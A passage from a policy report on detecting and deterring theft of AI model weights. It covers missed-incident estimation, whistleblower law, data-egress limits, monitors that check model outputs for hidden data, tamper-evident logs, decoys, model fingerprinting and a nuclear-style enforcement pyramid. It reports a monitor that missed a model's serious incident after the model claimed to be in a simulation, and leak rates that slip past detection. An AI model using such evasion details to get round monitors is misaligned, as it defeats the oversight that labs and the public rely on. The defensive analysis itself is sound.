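The July search therefore found three of the four incidents now known, or 75 per cent. With only four cases, that rate is very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 per cent. If other incidents remain undiscovered, the true rate was lower. The failure came from the choice of records to search, since Anthropic has not reported missing any incident in the 141,006 runs it examined. When a lab reports that a search found nothing, a regulator should first ask which records the lab left out.

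Ecologists have a way to estimate how many cases two searches have both missed, which they use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many of the second catch carry a mark. If the first search finds *n₁* cases, the second finds *n₂*, and *m* cases appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

One of Anthropic's searches found three incidents and the other found four, including the same three. The estimated total is therefore four, which would mean that none remain undiscovered. But the method assumes that the two searches are independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the wider search, and both searches relied on AI models to read transcripts, so both could have missed a kind of incident that such models tend to overlook.

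A regulator could use this method more reliably by having two unconnected teams search the same lab's records. If one team found six suspected intrusions, the other found five, and three were the same, the estimated total would be ten. The teams would have found eight between them, so both would have missed about two. The method works only for intrusions that left some trace in the records.

A search for stolen weights would probably do worse than Anthropic's search, because a spy has good reason to leave a deliberately misleading record or none at all. Anthropic's transcripts recorded what the models did and the reasons they gave, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide any of it. Yet when it tested new monitoring software on these transcripts, one monitor missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

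### What employees can reveal

An employee can tell a regulator things that a lab would not report about itself. The Indian Express reported in November 2026 that OpenAI staff had taken security concerns to senior executives and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after the hacker's intrusion that year. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and, Metz reported, said that his security concerns were not the reason.

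These employees described weak security, but none is known to have reported a theft of weights. Their warnings are still very useful to a regulator, who otherwise has to rely on what the lab chooses to show an auditor. But the warnings had mostly stayed inside the company until a journalist collected them.

SB 53 protects some employees who report such concerns to the government. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

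But the protection is poorly suited to weight theft. It covers employees whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes a security engineer who guards the weights but not a researcher who notices that anyone can download them. The employee must also reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. A silent theft is not a violation of SB 53, and neither is the company's failure to report it. The engineer's safest argument would be that the lab had ignored its own published framework for protecting unreleased weights, which the law requires it to follow.

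The researcher also has some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report violations. The RAISE Act won't protect an employee in New York, because the final version left out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Under SB 53, an employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees, but the law offers no reward for reporting. Rewards appear to matter. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study of large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41 per cent of fraud cases in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, though the industry may differ in other ways. A whistleblower's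 lawsuit also brought MORSECORP's false security score to court, and the whistleblower received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement.

Stronger protection for whistleblowers would make a lab less willing to hide a theft that its staff know about. If this protection raised the chance of exposure from 2 to 10 per cent, the lab would report whenever reporting cost less than $3 billion, up from $600 million. But it would also give a lab that hoped to keep quiet another reason not to look for thefts, since staff would be more likely to expose any it found. A duty to search removes that option, and employees can help enforce it, because an engineer may know that nobody has opened the access logs for months even without knowing whether a foreign state has the weights.

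## Can theft be made easier to detect, during or after the event?

An engineer can report that nobody reads the access logs, but reading them helps only if they contain traces of the theft. So far this report has treated the discovery rate, 5 per cent in the main example, as something the regulator cannot change. In practice it depends partly on a lab's equipment and records. A rule can require better equipment and records, which would raise the discovery rate and lower the fines needed for deterrence.

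### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are very large files, and a thief who copies them over a network needs

time = file size ÷ outgoing data rate

A lab that limits how fast data can leave its network forces a thief to stay longer, which gives staff more chances to notice. If staff have the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, their chance of noticing it within *T* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The table assumes a 1-terabyte file and an invented 1 per cent chance a day.

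| Outgoing data allowed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Chance that staff notice in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Almost none |
| 1,000 gigabytes a day | 1 day | 1% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 10% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 63% |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2.7 years | Over 99% |

A 1 per cent daily chance of discovery may be too high an estimate against a skilled spy. At 0.1 per cent, a 100-day transfer would have only about a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that compression also shortens the transfer. A lab should therefore set its limit on outgoing data well below what the full file size suggests.

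The lab should also log how much data each machine sends and where. Sending ten gigabytes a day to one unfamiliar address may look ordinary on any one day but very odd over three months of records.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data. The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) goes further. It would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on the data that can leave. Staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted disks. Large outgoing transfers would then never be routine, so a thief could not hide stolen weights among them. The drawback could be serious, because the rule might prevent a lab from training one model across several sites.

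None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A limit also can't go below what customers need, and companies that serve models often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. An intruder who hid the weights in that traffic might get them all out within days.

### Checking a model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to detect data hidden in a model's answers. A model generates one token at a time by calculating a probability for each possible next token, then using a random number to choose among them. Computers generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a second machine with the same model, question and seed should choose nearly the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in the answers has to change some of the tokens, and a trusted machine can detect the changes by repeating the calculation.

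The match is not perfect, because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change which token is chosen. In the experiments, these differences could have changed only about 2 per cent of tokens. An intruder could still hide data in the choice of those tokens, so the method limits how much data can leak but does not stop the leak entirely.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four publicly available models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity without being detected. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The lab also doesn't have to check every answer. If 1 per cent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

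The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as 10⁻² (1 per cent) per token in one place and 0.01 per cent per token in another. If false alarms were independent, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one at the lower rate, and more than 99 per cent would at the higher rate.

The 2025 paper left open how to combine the results from many tokens, which greatly affects accuracy. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this rule raised an alarm on at least 98 per cent of honest servers and missed the simpler of two simulated attacks entirely.

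Their own monitor accumulates evidence across answers. It starts with a score of 1 and after each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The value *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. Suppose *q* is 10 per cent and λ is 2. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 2.8, and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. If one answer in ten is suspicious, as expected, the score shrinks over time. If four in ten are suspicious, the score grows about sixteenfold every ten answers and passes the alarm level of 200 after about 20 answers.

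The real monitor averages seven such scores, for different degrees of mismatch. On honest traffic the average is not expected to grow, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. A further 1 in 200 allows for a wrong estimate of *q*, which makes the chance of even one false alarm at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. A regulator could therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate without expecting one from every honest lab each week. The guarantee holds only while customers' questions and the lab's software resemble those used for the estimate.

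In simulations the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every case of the simpler attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Against a better-informed intruder who leaked data slowly, it caught anywhere from all to none of the cases, depending on the model and the speed of the leak. The leaks it missed carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, which makes stealing a whole model this way impractical. Such a leak could still be enough to steal a password or an encryption key.

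Both methods assume that the intruder controls the server running the model but not the machine that checks it. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the log of messages is complete and that the intruder can't choose the seeds or predict which answers the lab will check. They exclude stolen hardware and signals sent through the timing of answers. The check also wouldn't catch weights taken by a developer with access to them, copied from a backup or carried out on a disk by an employee. Ding's uploads from his work laptop would not have passed through it.

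### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Investigators found that the company had generally kept its logs on the servers the intruders compromised, and that someone had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries did not prove that no suspicious activity had taken place.

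A lab can make tampering with its access log detectable by using a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Every hour, the lab could calculate a hash of its whole access log and send it to the regulator. If an intruder later deleted the line showing that he had read the weights, the log would no longer match the hash. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the log, so the regulator could store years of hashes without becoming a target.

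This technology is mature. Since 2018, partly because of DigiNotar, Google's Chrome browser has required new website certificates to appear in public logs built on the same principle. Rinberg and colleagues suggest similar logs for a lab's models and their answers.

A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the log since the lab sent the hash. If an intruder stops the system from recording his access, or uses an employee's normal account, the log will still match. The hashes would make little difference on the day of a theft, but they would make the searches that a regulator requires years later more trustworthy, provided that the lab also kept the logs.

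### Decoy files

A decoy is a worthless file that looks valuable. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so any access is suspicious. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, used decoys to catch a West German hacker who was selling American military information to the KGB. Stoll invented a missile-defence project and filled a directory with fake documents about it. The hacker spent so long reading them that investigators could trace his call. Later a man in Pittsburgh wrote to request more documents from the fake project, which showed that the stolen files had reached someone else.

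An AI lab could store fake weights beside the real ones and set an alert for when anyone opens them. A thief choosing at random among one real file and three decoys would pick a decoy first three times out of four. Decoys do little against insiders who work with the model, because they would know which file to take. They are cheap, and security companies already sell them. A regulator should require decoys without publishing what they look like, and could test them by having an auditor open one and time the lab's response.

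### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted copy inside a protected part of the hardware, where even someone who controls the rest of the server can't read it. The chip can also prove to an outsider which software it is running.

Commercial versions exist, but they fall short of what SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and that manufacturers don't guarantee protection against physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, and the standard's target date is 2028 or 2029. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's tasks. They ranked a tamper-proof module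 for weights, which still has to be designed and built, eighth.

Hardware of this kind mainly prevents theft, so it could make labs safer while lowering the share of thefts that are discovered (the discovery rate). Suppose clumsy thieves commit ten thefts and skilled thieves commit another ten, and the discovery rate is 40 per cent for the clumsy thefts and 5 per cent for the skilled ones, or 22.5 per cent overall. If better chips prevent all the clumsy thefts and half the skilled ones, five thefts remain and the overall rate falls to 5 per cent. A regulator that judged the chips by the discovery rate alone would conclude that they had failed.

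### Recognising a stolen model afterwards

If a suspect model appears in public, a developer can test whether it came from one of the developer's own models. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence. A fingerprint is a characteristic the model already has, such as a pattern in its weights or answers, while a watermark is one the developer adds. Some tests need only the suspect's answers, but others need its weights or internal calculations.

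Some tests put the same questions to the original model and the suspected copy, then compare their answers. One method, described in *Stemma* (2026), counts how often the two models continue a text in the same way. In a hypothetical case where unrelated models match the original on about 40 prompts in 100 and the suspect matches on 70, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead alter each question slightly and compare how the two models' answers change. They report better results than earlier methods of the same type on a standard benchmark. These tests require the developer to run the original, so a lab that deletes a retired model can no longer use them to identify a copy.

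*AttnDiff* (2026), which tests models by examining their internals, gives one of the clearer accuracy figures. It compared 36 models derived from Meta's Llama-2-7B with 33 unrelated ones. At one setting, the test identified all 36 derived models, and 82 per cent of the models it flagged were derived. It therefore also flagged eight of the 33 unrelated models, or about 24 per cent. If a regulator used this setting to screen 1,000 published models that included one stolen copy, it would probably find the copy along with about 242 unrelated models. A stricter setting would flag fewer unrelated models but might miss the copy.

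These tests are also small. By the rule used earlier for red-team tests, 36 successes in a row are still consistent with a miss rate as high as about 8 per cent. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) used pools of only 19 to 25 models for each original, and none of its originals had more than about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading lab's best models have.

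A thief can also change the model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists further training, merging with other models and distillation among the challenges for fingerprints based on a model's internal responses. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that distinguishing models from the same family remains difficult. A model distilled from millions of Claude's answers should resemble Claude even if nobody touched the weights, so a regulator can't tell from similar answers alone whether anyone stole them.

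Even a strong match may not settle an accusation. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared statistics from the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, and claimed that the two models were suspiciously similar. Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model. Anyone could repeat the analysis because both companies had published their weights, yet people still disagreed about what it proved.

Watermarks can give clearer evidence. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, and other users noticed that it resembled one from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a watermarked copy of an older model. Brown and colleagues found that watermarks in the weights are cheap and reasonably robust. If a lab marked each copy differently, it could also learn which copy had leaked.

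But Miqu was discovered because someone posted it online. To run any of these tests, an investigator needs the suspect model's weights or at least its answers, and a state that uses a stolen model in secret will provide neither. Even a perfect test would not raise the discovery rate for that kind of theft. A test could help if the state passed the model to a company that sold access to it, or if a spy brought out a copy.

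### What spies and defectors know

Theft by a state may leave better evidence in the thief's country than in the victim's, because people there had to order the theft and have to run the stolen model. Another country's intelligence service may intercept their messages, or one of them may defect. It is much less certain how soon, if ever, a regulator would find out.

The theft of atomic secrets is a discouraging precedent. Decoded Soviet messages identified Theodore Hall, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, as a Soviet source. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial could have exposed the codebreaking, which the US government kept secret until 1995. Melita Norwood, a secretary in London, passed British atomic research to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. A former KGB archivist brought evidence of this to Britain in 1992, but MI5, the British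 security service, did not consult the government's lawyers about prosecuting her until 1999.

An AI regulator would probably have similar trouble. A 2013 presidential order told US agencies to write unclassified reports about cyber threats to specific targets and pass them on quickly, as long as this did not endanger sources. The reports were meant to warn the targets, who may then say nothing to a regulator. *AI Security Priorities* says that companies without suitably vetted staff can't receive classified warnings. The experts it surveyed ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance.

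A legislature could require intelligence agencies to tell a few cleared officials at the regulator whenever they have good evidence that someone has stolen a lab's weights. Agencies already write some reports in two parts, with a version below a dividing line that omits the source so it can be shared more widely. In that version, an agency might tell the regulator only to examine a certain lab's records from March. The regulator could then find its own evidence that it could show a court.

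If intelligence agencies shared more of what they know, the regulator could learn of more thefts even if no more were detected. For example, if agencies learned of 20 per cent of thefts but passed on only a quarter of those, the regulator would hear about 5 per cent. Full sharing would raise that to 20 per cent. Nobody outside the agencies knows the real figures, and an agency will sometimes have good reason to withhold information to protect a source who could also reveal the next theft.

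### What a regulator could require and check

A regulator should first require measures that already work and that an auditor can test without relying on the lab's word.

| Measure | Ready now? | How to check it | Likely effect on the discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and logs for outgoing data | Yes | Try to send out a dummy file | Raises it for thefts over the network |
| Checks on a model's answers | Tested in research on smaller models | Alter some answers on a test server and see whether an alarm follows | Raises it for one route |
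| Log hashes held outside the lab | Yes | Recalculate the hashes from the lab's logs | Raises it mainly in later searches |
| Decoy files | Yes | Open one without warning | Raises it for thieves who have to explore |
| Secure hardware | Partly | Inspect the chips and the proof of what software they run | Uncertain, since it mainly prevents thefts |
| Fingerprints and watermarks | Partly | Test them on known copies and unrelated models | Raises it only if the thief exposes the copy |
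| Reports from intelligence services | Needs a law and cleared officials | Leave it to a legislative committee with access to secrets | Could raise it, by an unknown amount |

Outgoing-data limits, outside hashes and decoys are the best candidates for an immediate rule. The regulator could ask labs to try the answer checks on some of their servers first, since nobody has published results for the largest models. It could also require each lab to watermark its weights and securely keep a working copy of every retired model, so that the lab can test a suspected stolen model years later.

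The improvement will probably be smaller than it looks, because thieves can change their methods. Suppose that 5 per cent of thefts are discovered, whatever the method, and that 30 per cent of thieves copy weights over the lab's network. If limits and logs raise the discovery rate for network thefts to 60 per cent, the overall rate rises to about 22 per cent. If thieves then learn about the limits and only 5 per cent of them still use the network, the overall rate falls to about 8 per cent.

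The limits would still have helped somewhat, because the other thieves would have to recruit an employee or get into a building, which is slower and riskier than working from an office abroad. Covert tests could measure the change on the routes testers are allowed to use.

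## How would a pyramid escalate on substitute evidence?

Audits, covert tests and searches produce evidence even in years when nobody discovers a theft, and a regulator has to decide how severely to respond to that evidence. American nuclear regulators had a similar problem, because a company can run a reactor badly for years without an accident, and regulators need to act before one happens.

### How a reactor moves through the action matrix

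Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, it rated each reactor about once every two years and could put a poor performer on a watch list. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, thought the list led to little except observation. UCS's *Reactor Oversight Process* cites Dresden, an Illinois plant that stayed on the list for nearly eight of the old system's last ten years.

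Under the newer process, the NRC assesses every reactor each quarter. The evidence consists of its inspectors' findings and about twenty performance indicators, such as how often a reactor has shut down unexpectedly. The plants compile the indicators, and the NRC validates them. UCS, which sat on the panel that evaluated the pilot, explains that the evidence covers seven areas of reactor safety, radiation protection and security (UCS 2011).

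The NRC gives each indicator and finding a colour. For findings, green means very low significance for safety or security, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. The indicator for unexpected shutdowns turns white above three per 7,000 hours of operation, yellow above six and red above 25. For many inspection findings, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. White starts at an increase of one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000.

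The colours determine a reactor's column in a table called the action matrix. The details in the NRC manual have changed over the years, but the outline is simple.

| Column | Typical reason for being there | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every result is green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results in different areas | An extra inspection of the cause |
| 3 | A yellow result, or several white ones in the same area | A broader extra inspection |
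| 4 | A red result, several yellow ones, or a problem that persists | Inspection of the whole plant, attention from headquarters and possibly legal orders |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

In October 2010, operators at Browns Ferry in Alabama discovered that a valve in one reactor's emergency cooling system would not open. No emergency had required the valve, but the NRC still issued a red finding the following May. That finding put the reactor in column 4, and the NRC inspected the plant much more heavily for over two years. The NRC can move a plant to another column as soon as it finalises a finding worse than green, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

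An AI regulator could copy the fixed link between evidence and response, but it would lack the NRC's estimates of risk. Engineers know how often valves and pumps fail, so they can roughly calculate how much a broken valve adds to the chance of core damage, but nobody can calculate how much more likely a foreign state is to steal a model's weights if forty engineers can copy them. The regulator would have to grade such findings by judgement, and it should say so.

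The way the NRC discloses security findings is also worth copying. The NRC tells the public whether a finding was green or worse, but not what the weakness was. An AI regulator could likewise announce that a lab had failed without revealing details that would help a thief.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubing and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure coolant at that spot.

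The performance indicators appear to have given no warning. None measured corrosion of the lid. The closest one tracked coolant leaking from known sources, but this leak was small and its source had not been identified. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have found the corrosion but that its oversight did not produce accurate information about the plant. The NRC also considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

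There had been many other signs. Air coolers inside the reactor building needed cleaning nine times in 1999, after several years of needing none, according to Nuclear Engineering International. FirstEnergy attributed their reddish-brown colour to corrosion in the coolers themselves. It later acknowledged that staff had noticed each problem but that "no collective significance was recognised". David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, said in an Ideastream documentary (2002) that by 1998 boric acid crystals on the vessel were so thick that staff couldn't see the metal. He said FirstEnergy had not reported these earlier signs to the NRC.

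The NRC missed another chance in 2001. After other plants found cracked tubing, it asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. GAO found that the process behind this decision lacked credibility, partly because the NRC had no specific guidance on when to make a plant shut down. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the reactor running.

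Restarting the reactor was slow and demanding. In a letter, the NRC (2002) made restarting conditional on its approval. The agency set specific criteria for the plant to meet, an oversight panel drew up a restart checklist, and officials held regular public meetings near the plant. The reactor restarted in March 2004.

A regulator of AI labs could easily repeat the earlier mistakes. It would measure what it can count, such as how many accounts can read the weights or how quickly a lab installs security updates. A lab could score well on these and still have a spy among its administrators. If the regulator then tested that lab less often because of its good scores, it would take longer to discover its mistake. If a covert test catches 80 per cent of weak labs, a weak lab would take 1.25 years on average to fail one when tested every year, and five years when tested every four years. The regulator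 could reduce paperwork for labs with good scores, but it should still test every lab covertly each year.

### An illustrative pyramid for AI labs

The pyramid below is hypothetical, and no government has adopted it. Its deadlines are guesses at what a competent lab could manage. A "key safeguard" is one of the short list of safeguards that heavy penalties should depend on, such as restricting direct access to the weights.

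| Rung | Trigger | Response | Time to repair | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary oversight | No confirmed gap in a key safeguard | Yearly audit and covert test, with advice on smaller gaps | 90 days for a small gap | None needed |
| 2. Formal warning | A confirmed gap in a key safeguard, or failure of both the audit and the covert test | Written notice, second audit and unannounced inspection | 30 days | A different team confirms the repair |
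| 3. Penalty | The gap is still open after the deadline | A fine, followed by a further fine every week | 14 days | Confirmed repair, then six months without a repeat |
| 4. Restriction | Concealment, refusal of access, or a gap still open after a fine | No new copies of the weights and no training of a more capable model | 14 days | Full access to records, and new testers fail to reach a dummy file |
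| 5. Suspension | The lab breaks the restrictions, or leaves a proven route to the weights open | The lab takes the model offline and disconnects the weights from every network | Until the repair is complete | The lab completes a restart checklist and the regulator approves |

At every level of the pyramid, if anyone finds a working route to the weights, the lab must block it within 24 hours, even if the permanent repair takes a month. The lab must also search its old records for signs that somebody has already used the route. These are protective measures, so the regulator can demand them before it knows who was at fault.

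A discovered theft would lead to the same measures and an investigation, but it would not by itself move the lab up the pyramid. A lab that had kept every required safeguard would stay at the same level, and one that had ignored a warning would face the penalty for ignoring it.

Restriction gives the regulator an option between a fine and closure. Suspending a lab's main product would disrupt millions of customers, so the lab might reasonably doubt that a government would do it. A threat to stop new training is more believable, since labs have survived such pauses. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

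### Honest gaps and dishonest ones

The same weakness can deserve very different treatment. Suppose again that forty engineers can copy the weights when only twelve should be able to, this time because a software update restored some old permissions overnight. The lab finds out when the auditor tries an ordinary engineer's account, and it cuts off the extra access that afternoon. This is an honest gap, so the lab pays nothing and soon returns to ordinary oversight, but it gets a formal warning because the safeguard is a key one. If the lab had found and reported the gap itself, advice would have been enough.

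A month later, the forty engineers still have their access because removing it would delay a project. The lab has chosen to leave the gap unrepaired. The weekly fine should exceed the cost of the delay. If the project is worth $10 million a week to the lab, paying a fine of $1 million a week is cheaper than removing the access.

In a case of concealment, a manager knows about the forty engineers but gives the auditor a list of twelve, or removes their access for the week of the audit and restores it afterwards. This is worse than the gap because it makes the rest of the lab's evidence doubtful. The regulator has to prove that somebody knew. A wrong list alone may be a mistake, but access removed only for the audit is hard to explain innocently. Once the regulator has proof, it should move the lab straight to restriction.

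A lab may also refuse to let the auditor test an account at all. Refusal doesn't prove that a lab is weak, because a strong lab might worry about its customers' privacy or about showing its defences to a private firm. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab is weak, and that 30 per cent of weak labs and 10 per cent of strong ones refuse. A refusal would raise that chance to about 56 per cent. Now suppose the regulator offers to send vetted inspectors who work on the lab's own machines and take nothing away. If 30 per cent of weak labs still refuse but only 2 per cent of strong ones do, a refusal would raise the chance from 30 to about 87 per cent. Once the regulator has removed most of the honest reasons for refusing, it can reasonably treat a lab that still refuses more harshly.

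### Adding an audit to a covert test

FirstEnergy's staff noticed each sign of corrosion but didn't consider them together. A regulator can combine the evidence from audits and tests, as in this example, where the figures are still invented. Of 1,000 labs, 300 are weak. An audit finds fault with 60 per cent of weak labs and 20 per cent of strong ones. A covert test, in which testers try to copy a dummy file unnoticed, succeeds against 80 per cent of weak labs and 30 per cent of strong ones.

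An adverse audit alone raises the probability that a lab is weak from 30 to 56 per cent. If the two results are independent, 144 of the 300 weak labs fail both checks (60 per cent of 80 per cent), and so do 42 of the 700 strong ones. A lab that fails both therefore has about a 77 per cent chance of being weak (144 in 186).

A regulator can also use the calculation to decide when to ease off. A lab that passes both checks has only about a 6 per cent chance of being weak, whereas in the earlier example a year without a discovered theft barely changed the estimated chance of weakness. If a lab fails the audit but then passes the covert test, the chance that it is weak falls to about 27 per cent, slightly below the initial estimate.

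But the two checks may not be independent. A strong lab might have one broken log server, which the auditor writes up and which also stops the defenders from noticing the testers. The regulator would then be counting one fault twice. To allow for this, it has to ask how often a lab that has already failed the audit also fails the test:

odds after both = starting odds × (60% ÷ 20%) × (share of faulted weak labs that fail the test ÷ share of faulted strong labs that fail it)

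If the results are independent, the last ratio is 80 ÷ 30. With some overlap, it might be 90 ÷ 60. With complete overlap, every faulted lab of either kind fails the test, so the ratio is 1.

| Overlap between audit and test | Weak labs failing both | Strong labs failing both | Chance that such a lab is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 42 | 77% |
| Some | 162 | 84 | 66% |
| Complete | 180 | 140 | 56% |

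If the two checks overlap completely, the covert test adds nothing to an adverse audit. The regulator can reduce the overlap by hiring unconnected teams and by not giving the testers the audit report. When a lab fails both checks, the regulator should also ask whether one fault could explain both results. At Davis-Besse, staff blamed much of the boric acid on known leaks from joints above the lid, an innocent explanation that accounted for several signs. They could have tested that explanation by repairing the joints and checking whether the deposits stopped.

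How sure the regulator needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Acting makes sense if

suspicion > harm to a strong lab ÷ (harm to a strong lab + benefit at a weak lab)

Suppose an unannounced inspection costs a strong lab $2 million in lost time and prevents an average of $50 million in harm at a weak one. The regulator should then inspect whenever it thinks the chance that a lab is weak is above about 4 per cent. If suspension costs a strong lab $5 billion and prevents $1 billion of harm at a weak one, the threshold for suspension is about 83 per cent. If the regulator puts the chance at 77 per cent, it should inspect the lab immediately but not suspend it.

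A second failed covert test, run by different people, would raise the probability that the lab is weak from 77 to about 90 per cent if that test were also independent. Even then, a court is unlikely to uphold a fine imposed on the grounds that a lab is probably weak. The regulator can use the probability to decide where to send inspectors, but to impose a penalty it should have to prove something specific, such as that an account could copy the weights on 3 May and still could on 3 June.

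### Requiring proof before permission

In this pyramid, a lab may train and keep any model until the regulator finds something wrong. A stricter rule would require a lab to show that its security was adequate before it trained or held a model above a set level of capability. Governments already apply this kind of rule to new medicines and airliners.

The best argument for such a rule is that the loss is irreversible. A regulator can't recall stolen weights from a foreign intelligence service the way it can withdraw a harmful medicine. The rule would have to cover training and storage as well as release, because a thief can copy a model months before any customer sees it.

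Whether proof is worth waiting for depends on how much the lab can improve in the meantime. Suppose a six-week delay costs $1 billion and lets the lab cut the chance of losing that model from 20 to 5 per cent. The delay pays for itself if a theft would cost society more than

$1 billion ÷ 0.15 = about $6.7 billion

If the improvements stop criminals but barely hinder a state, the chance of theft might fall only to 18 per cent. The theft would then have to cost more than $50 billion to justify the same delay.

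Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, partly to strengthen the protection of the weights, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for legislation. Under one of them, InfoCom explains, the government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. That comes close to proof before permission, but Anthropic itself decided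 how long to delay its next model and will judge whether it has done enough.

OpenAI has moved towards written proof, though of safety rather than the security of model weights. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

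The statement seems to be about what a model might do rather than who might steal it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* lists three technical subjects for the documentation: isolation of the model, monitoring, and alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as intended. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the isolation as a way to prevent the model from escaping, and notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. Neither account mentions outsiders copying the weights, though some of the measures, such as repeated test attacks on research computers and records that nobody can alter, would also hinder a thief.

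OpenAI's procedure would also suit theft quite well. 卜 reports that a colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety argument, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone finds a new weakness that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause the affected training. A lab could have the dissenting colleague explain how a spy would copy the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since said that a model needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI, like Anthropic, still gives itself permission to proceed.

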